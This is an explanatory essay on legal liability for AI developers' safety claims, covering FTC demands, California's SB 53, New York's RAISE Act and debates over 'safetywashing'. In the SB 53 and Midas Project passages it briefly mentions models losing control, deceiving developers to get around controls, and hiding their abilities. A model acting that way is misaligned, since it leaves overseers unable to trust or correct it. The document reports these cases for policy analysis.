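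On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal document demands, each more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed person who said the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC".

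Twelve days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Curi (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demand. The spokesperson also said, without naming them, that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day. It had warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

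The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies advertised with what they did. The agency has not publicly identified any statement as false, and a demand for documents is not an accusation. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, regardless of what the companies claimed. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. It is not publicly known which incidents interest the agency most, which other companies it is investigating, or whether it will sue anyone.

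### What California's SB 53 adds

Consumer law was not written for claims about bioweapons or runaway AI, which often reach regulators and journalists before customers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some of these claims. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

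Each of these companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A company that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not expressly require a list of every change, so a company could perhaps give one general justification and still make some of the silent revisions that Zhu measured.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive's sincere claim would probably not count as reasonable if the executive had ignored the test results.

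The exemption protects only statements, so it does not excuse a company for failing to follow its own framework, which is a separate violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers such as weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. The claim "safe for teenagers" therefore falls outside the law, even if it is false. Many of the 80 losses of control that California alleges might also fall outside it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control usually counts as one only if it causes death or bodily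 injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

This may help explain why California cited its older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, rather than SB 53, on the first page of its complaint against OpenAI. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because breaking another law can count as unfair competition in California.

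### The Midas Project's allegation

In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as "High" in hacking ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards at that rating in case the model itself misbehaved, for example by deceiving staff or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

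OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI told Fortune magazine that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

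No court has decided who was right. OpenAI's reading may be the one it intended, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to do serious damage. But OpenAI wrote the framework, and readers had no reason to know about a condition the text did not make clear. In an advertising case, OpenAI would be responsible for any false meaning reasonable consumers took from its words. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so a company may benefit from writing one that is unclear.

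### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. If a developer fails to file a required report or makes a false statement, the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

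A second state with similar rules makes it harder for a company to dismiss California's law as a minor local problem. The higher penalty for repeat violations is also sensible, because a repeated falsehood is less likely to be an honest mistake. But even $3 million is a small sum for companies that earn billions.

### Does liability make safety claims more honest?

Liability can work like the $50 million bond in the earlier example, which a careless developer was more likely to forfeit. But even a careful company that fears a lawsuit may switch to a vague claim or make none at all.

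Suppose a specific claim, such as "blocks 99% of these requests", earns a developer $3 million more in sales than a vague one, such as "we take safety seriously", which carries no legal risk. As in the bond example, a careful developer has a 2% chance of losing a lawsuit over the specific claim, and a careless one has a 40% chance.

| Penalty | Careful developer expects to pay | Careless developer expects to pay | Who makes the specific claim |
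|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $0.1 million | $2 million | Both |
| $50 million | $1 million | $20 million | Only the careful one |
| $200 million | $4 million | $80 million | Neither |

Customers can't tell the two developers apart when the penalty is small, because both make the specific claim, or when it is very large, because both are vague. The table's numbers are invented, but actual penalties could fall at either end of it. A single $1 million fine under SB 53 would barely deter a company with a large contract at stake. Florida's law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and if a court counted 100,000 users as separate violations, the total could reach $1 billion. Companies can also pay large sums in settlements, as Meta did in August 2026 when it settled claims over children's safety on social media for $18 billion.

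A good-faith exception helps with the third row. If it protected the careful developer in three out of four lawsuits that it would otherwise lose, the developer's expected cost would fall from $4 million to $1 million, low enough for it to make specific claims again. The careless developer would get little help because it had no reasonable basis for its claim. The exception works only if courts can distinguish careful developers from careless ones, which would require good records of what each company knew.

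A company's disclosure of a risk can become evidence against it in a lawsuit. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes when given unsafe inputs. Florida now quotes that passage in a complaint to argue that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous and ignored the problem. A lawyer who reads the complaint might advise the next company to leave such a sentence out. But omitting a known danger can be deceptive. A company that gave a clear warning also has a better defence, though a sentence in a long technical report is probably not a clear warning to a parent.

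Securities law gives companies a stronger reason to disclose risks. Anthropic's warning to investors about "catastrophic or existential risks" makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company hid them. Such warnings can still be too general to help anyone judge how safe a particular model is.

Nobody appears to have measured whether liability has made AI developers more or less open. The threat of liability did not stop OpenAI from publishing its unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra's safety research on 4 November, when nine states were already suing the company and the FTC was demanding documents. But California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A company that expects a trial has good reason to be careful with such details, even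 if it has nothing shameful to hide.

Lawmakers can discourage silence by requiring disclosure, as SB 53 does for frameworks and for the reports that accompany new models. They have found it harder to prevent vagueness, because a company that must obey its own framework has a reason to promise little in it. Anthropic has loosened its policy since SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law caused the change. A regulator could reduce the problem by specifying some of what companies must report, such as a refusal rate on a standard set of requests, so that they couldn't give a vague description instead.

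Lawsuits can also make it possible to check claims that no outside evaluator has managed to verify. Lawyers can demand internal messages and question executives under oath, whereas METR could see only what a company agreed to show it. The public learned about the 80 losses of control because California sued. But lawsuits usually begin after the harm, can take years, and often end in a settlement. If OpenAI settles before trial, much of the evidence about its safety claims may never become public.

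## The charge of safetywashing and the replies to it

Safetywashing means presenting work, products or a company as safer, or more devoted to safety, than the facts warrant. A developer can win a lawsuit over its safety claims and still face this charge, because a court in a deception case considers whether particular statements were likely to mislead customers, while critics are often judging the company's whole reputation. Critics also differ in what they mean by the word.

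### How the word spread

The term "safetywashing" is modeled on "greenwashing". Seele and Schultz (2022), in *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing*, trace "greenwashing" to the biologist Jay Westerveld, who in 1986 objected to hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake, which also saved the hotels money on laundry. One person who worked on AI ethics in 2018 remembers hearing "safety-washing" often at the time, mostly on Twitter, but little of that early use is on record.

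The word caught on among people worried about catastrophic risks after a post titled "Safetywashing" appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2022. The post drew an analogy to the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on advertisements about it. Its AI example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate all kinds of software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The post predicted that as more money and talent went into AI alignment, more people would have a reason to pass their projects off as alignment work.

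In 2023 Vaintrob published a similar warning, "Beware safety-washing". Vaintrob wrote that a company could, for example, pick whichever idea of safety was convenient, or set up a safety team, feature it in the press and give it little power. Vaintrob worried that a company that already gets approval for the safety label has less reason to work on safety.

Critics soon applied the term to other targets. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applied it to research, such as work that improves a model's reasoning but that developers advertise as making the model respect human values. Ren and colleagues later measured this kind of confusion in benchmarks. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology accused governments, writing in AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that world leaders at Bletchley had lent legitimacy to company methods that had little to do with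 safety engineering. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects to the label "safety" itself, arguing that the safeguards developers build into models are security measures and don't deserve the name even when they succeed.

### Related charges

| Charge | What the company misrepresents | Does it have to be deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwashing | Its effect on the environment | Not according to European regulators |
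| Ethics washing | How well it can govern itself without new laws | Usually |
| AI washing | How much AI it uses, or how powerful the AI is | Usually |
| Safetywashing | How safe its AI is, or how much it cares | Disputed |
| Lying | Anything | Yes |
| Honest error | Anything | No |

Ethics washing is the concept closest to safetywashing. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner describes a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who repeatedly told a conference how ethically the company behaved, and who blamed the British government for DeepMind receiving 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

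The philosopher Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He had been one of 52 experts who wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission, of whom 23 came from companies and only four were philosophers. A company can safetywash even when there is no law to avoid, simply to impress customers or recruits.

AI washing makes a product sound cleverer than it is. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled its first such cases, against two investment advisers. One, Delphia, had claimed that its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that later cases have included criminal charges against individual officers. A company that exaggerates the danger of its own model may be guilty of both AI washing and safetywashing.

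People disagree most about intent. Seele and Schultz define "machinewashing", their term for misleading claims about ethical AI, as a strategy, which implies intent. By contrast, the *Progress Report on Greenwashing* (2023) from ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, counts a claim as greenwashing if it does not "clearly and fairly reflect" the facts about a company or product, even if nobody meant to mislead and no investor lost money. That approach suits outsiders, who can compare a claim with the facts more easily than they can establish what an executive intended.

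### Four invented cases

None of the four companies below tells an outright lie.

Suppose ten people build a chatbot to help children with homework and sincerely believe it is safe. They ask it 200 harmful questions in English, it refuses them all, and they advertise it as "thoroughly tested and safe for children". Those refusals are decent evidence that its failure rate on similar questions is below 1.5%, but almost no evidence of how it responds to a child who writes in Spanish or keeps arguing for half an hour.

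The team meant well and the chatbot may be safe, but the claim is still open to objection because it goes further than the evidence. Under ESMA's approach the claim would count as washing, while Seele and Schultz would presumably call it a mistake. Berjon, who writes about technology and ethics, uses "ethicswishing" for a similar overconfidence among people who are committed to ethics and understand technology. Intent becomes important once somebody sends the team a harmful conversation in Spanish. If they then correct the advertisement, they made an honest error, but if they leave it up, they are knowingly misleading parents.

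A company can make its safety effort look larger by renaming ordinary quality work. For example, a company with 40 people working on safety and 120 who fix crashes and wrong answers could move them all into a new Safety Division and announce that its safety staff has quadrupled. The division would have 160 people, but they would all be doing the same work as before.

The effect on readers matters most here, because the announcement invites them to believe that safety work has increased. The managers are more to blame if they wanted that effect than if they just wanted a tidier organisation chart, but the announcement is misleading either way. The company has one good defence if its product gives medical advice, because fixing wrong answers then prevents injuries, and it could fairly have called those 120 people safety staff all along. It still couldn't call the change of name an expansion.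 Ren and colleagues propose a similar rule for research, under which developers should claim better safety only if safety has improved by more than general ability would explain.

A true safety claim can distract from a larger risk. Suppose a developer advertises that its public chatbot refuses 99.9% of requests for help with weapons, and an independent laboratory confirms the figure, but the developer's staff use a more powerful model with no such safeguards. Something like this may be common. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that AI companies often have not applied safeguards to the models they use internally.

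The claim is true and verified, so the charge depends entirely on the claim's effect. A critic would have to show that the other risk is larger and that the advertisement drew attention away from it. People disagree strongly about whether present harms or threats to human survival are the larger risk, so a company that worked on both could be accused by both sides. *AI Safety* (2024) warns that companies could sell racist policing software or discriminatory insurance pricing under the label "safe AI", and Dobbe thinks talk of human extinction distracts from harms that AI already does. Vaintrob had nearly the opposite concern, that companies would make chatbots less offensive and call that safety while the threat to human survival remained.

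No advertisement can list every risk, so distracting readers from other risks seems too weak a basis on its own for the charge of safetywashing. The charge becomes fair when the company invites a wider conclusion, for example by putting the 99.9% figure under the heading "Why you can trust us".

A developer promises to give outside testers 90 days with every model before release. It keeps the promise four times, at a cost of about $2 million each time. Then a competitor launches early, and waiting a fifth time would cost $200 million. The developer drops the rule and announces that it has done so.

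Outsiders did test four models, which is more than a safetywashed promise usually delivers. If the executives meant to keep the promise whatever it cost, they failed but did not mislead anyone. If they had privately agreed to drop it once it cost more than $50 million, they misled everyone who took it as unconditional, even during the years they kept it. Whether this was safetywashing therefore depends on what the executives intended when they made the promise, which outsiders can rarely establish. The philosopher Luciano Floridi's term "ethics shirking", which Seele and Schultz include in their survey of definitions, may fit better than "safetywashing". It means doing less ethical work as the return on it seems to fall.

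The case resembles the leading developers' retreat from their pledges to pause, although those pledges had never become as expensive to keep. ESMA found that pledges about future environmental performance were particularly prone to greenwashing and asked companies to disclose the assumptions behind them. An AI developer could similarly disclose its assumptions by stating in advance what would make it abandon a promise.

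### The argument that safety signals do harm

The broader charge of safetywashing is that unverified safety signals, taken together, leave people worse off. Unlike an objection to one misleading advertisement, it depends on claims about society as a whole, and it has four premises.

1. Unverified safety signals raise trust.
2. The trust they produce exceeds the evidence.
3. That trust relaxes scrutiny, or draws talent and money to companies that haven't earned it.
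4. This does more harm than the signals do good.

Experiments can test whether a signal raises trust by showing it to some people and not to others. Studies of certification labels come close to this design, and several, though not all, found a modest rise in trust.

Showing that the trust exceeds the evidence is harder, because researchers also need to know how safe the system is. Edelman checked how websites with seals behaved, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI safety claims. Researchers can show that a company's statement exceeds its evidence much more easily than they can show that readers believed the statement.

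The evidence on scrutiny comes mainly from another industry. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. All three groups were less inclined to seek strict regulation after learning that companies had joined a fairly modest voluntary programme, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. A single company's pledge would therefore probably not hold off a law, but an industry-wide pledge might. Most of the leading American AI developers signed the White House commitments of 2023.

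Surveys conflict on whether trust goes with lower support for AI regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people with high trust in AI may be less supportive of government intervention. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, and respondents in all seven preferred safety to innovation. The two surveys asked about different kinds of trust, since someone can trust a chatbot and distrust its maker. Neither can establish causation, because people who dislike regulation may also be more inclined to trust AI. An experiment like Malhotra's, with AI safety frameworks in place of environmental programmes, would be better evidence than either.

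Amodei's account of why people join Anthropic suggests that safety practices attract recruits. That is harmful only if the practices are worse than the recruits believe or the recruits would have done more good elsewhere.

The premise that the harm outweighs the good is the weakest of the four, because it requires a comparison with a world in which companies published no unverified safety claims. Suppose voluntary frameworks lead companies to run tests that lower the risk of a serious accident by 1 percentage point, and a strict law would lower it by a further 3. If the frameworks reduce the law's chance of passing from 50% to 30%, they add 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points of risk on average, which is less than the 1 point they remove. If they reduce its chance to 10%, they add 1.2 points and do more harm than good. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates to replace them. Critics need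 this premise to argue that companies should stop publishing such claims altogether, but not to argue that a company should correct one misleading statement.

### Can anyone prove the charge?

Soon after Vaintrob's warning appeared, a reader objected that outsiders can measure a factory's carbon emissions, but nobody agrees on the right way to make AI safe, so the term "safetywashing" could be used to attack anyone with a different approach. A researcher who thinks extinction is unlikely and works on faulty medical software is making AI safer by any ordinary standard, but could still be accused of safetywashing. An accused company also can't point to an accepted measurement that would clear its name. One definition of greenwashing that Seele and Schultz cite requires an outside accusation. If safetywashing were defined the same way, a company's guilt would depend partly on whether an outsider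 had accused it.

Critics can answer that they don't need to agree on what safety is to see that a claim goes beyond its evidence. ESMA's list of common faults includes cherry-picking, omission, ambiguity and exaggeration, and a reader with the company's records could find any of these. Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical commitment seriously, including independent outside oversight and a clear statement of what happens when the commitment conflicts with the law. Outsiders can also grade safety frameworks one criterion at a time, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* does.

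The answer works well for specific claims but poorly for reputations. The same evaluation gave xAI 75% on a criterion about encouraging staff to speak up, because the company's framework promises to protect whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute's index gave xAI an F overall. The first score measured a written commitment and the second a panel's view of the company, and neither can establish whether xAI is devoted to safety. A critic who says it is not should be able to name evidence that would change that verdict.

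### Something to hold companies to

Even an insincere promise can be useful to people who want to enforce it. Researchers could score sixteen companies on the White House commitments only because the companies had made them. The states suing OpenAI rely heavily on its own statements. In *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026), a former lawyer observes that either an independent evaluator or a court eventually tests a company's safety claims, and that the evaluator is cheaper. On this view, critics should want companies to make more claims, as long as the claims are specific.

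Critics reply that the public can't check most of these claims. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* itself concluded that future commitments need clear definitions and a way for the public to verify them if they are to have much influence on companies. Companies also choose what to promise. *The Conscience Fallacy* argues that a developer picks the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and then judges its own safeguards sufficient, so the company whose conduct is in question decides which risks society should tolerate. Critics who hold a company to its own framework may have to ignore whatever the framework leaves out.

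This rejoinder shows that promises are an incomplete basis for criticism, but not that critics would be better off without them.

### From voluntary documents to legal duties

Metzinger and Wagner feared that voluntary ethics would replace law. In Europe it didn't, at least not permanently. The Commission published its ethics guidelines in April 2019, and the European Union adopted its binding AI Act in 2024. The Act contains several absolute prohibitions, which Metzinger had complained the guidelines lacked. In a 2019 article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject.

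Safety frameworks took a similar path, from voluntary documents to a requirement for large developers under California's SB 53. Dismissing the early frameworks as safetywashing would have meant rejecting a draft of what became a legal duty. The legal requirement may also reduce misleading claims in the documents, since ESMA found regulatory documents less exposed to greenwashing than marketing material, labels and voluntary reports.

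Critics can reply that delay was part of Metzinger's definition, and that five years is a long time in AI. They can also point out that lawmakers who copy a voluntary document may copy its weaknesses, as California did when it let each developer write its own framework. A formal requirement doesn't guarantee honest testing either. Dobbe recalls the Peanut Corporation of America, which operated under a certification system. When its peanuts tested positive for salmonella, the chief executive ordered staff to test again until they got a negative result. Nine people died, and he was sentenced to 28 years in prison.

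The European history is still evidence against the strong version of the charge, which is that voluntary measures prevent laws. The measures may have delayed or weakened Europe's laws, but nobody can observe what lawmakers would have done without them.

### The cost of cynicism

If customers dismiss every safety claim as marketing, a careful developer gains nothing by making an expensive one. In the earlier hospital example, the developer would stop paying to open its records if the hospital assumed the inspection was for show. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) describes a similar reaction in technology policy, where anger at ethics washing had led people to treat moral philosophy itself as a cover for bad behaviour.

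Some recent critics claim that AI executives warn about catastrophe to raise share prices or keep out competitors. Alexander (2026) disputes this in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Amodei was discussing such risks in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. These are good reasons to doubt that the companies invented the danger. They are much weaker evidence about how the companies behave, since someone can sincerely believe in a danger and still run a company that overstates its precautions.

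More careful critics object to particular actions. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (September 2026) called Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. Ten weeks later, Anthropic announced a six-week training delay. A critic could reasonably find that delay too short, but a critic who would have dismissed a delay of any length is not judging Anthropic by the evidence.

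Critics also deny that doubting unverified claims punishes careful companies. A hospital that ignores pledges but pays extra for a system backed by a test it can repeat still rewards the careful developer, and gives the others a reason to submit to the same test. This works only if such a test is available, and there may be none for hidden aims or for what happens inside a company. In those cases, a hospital that refuses to credit weaker evidence will treat careful and careless developers alike.
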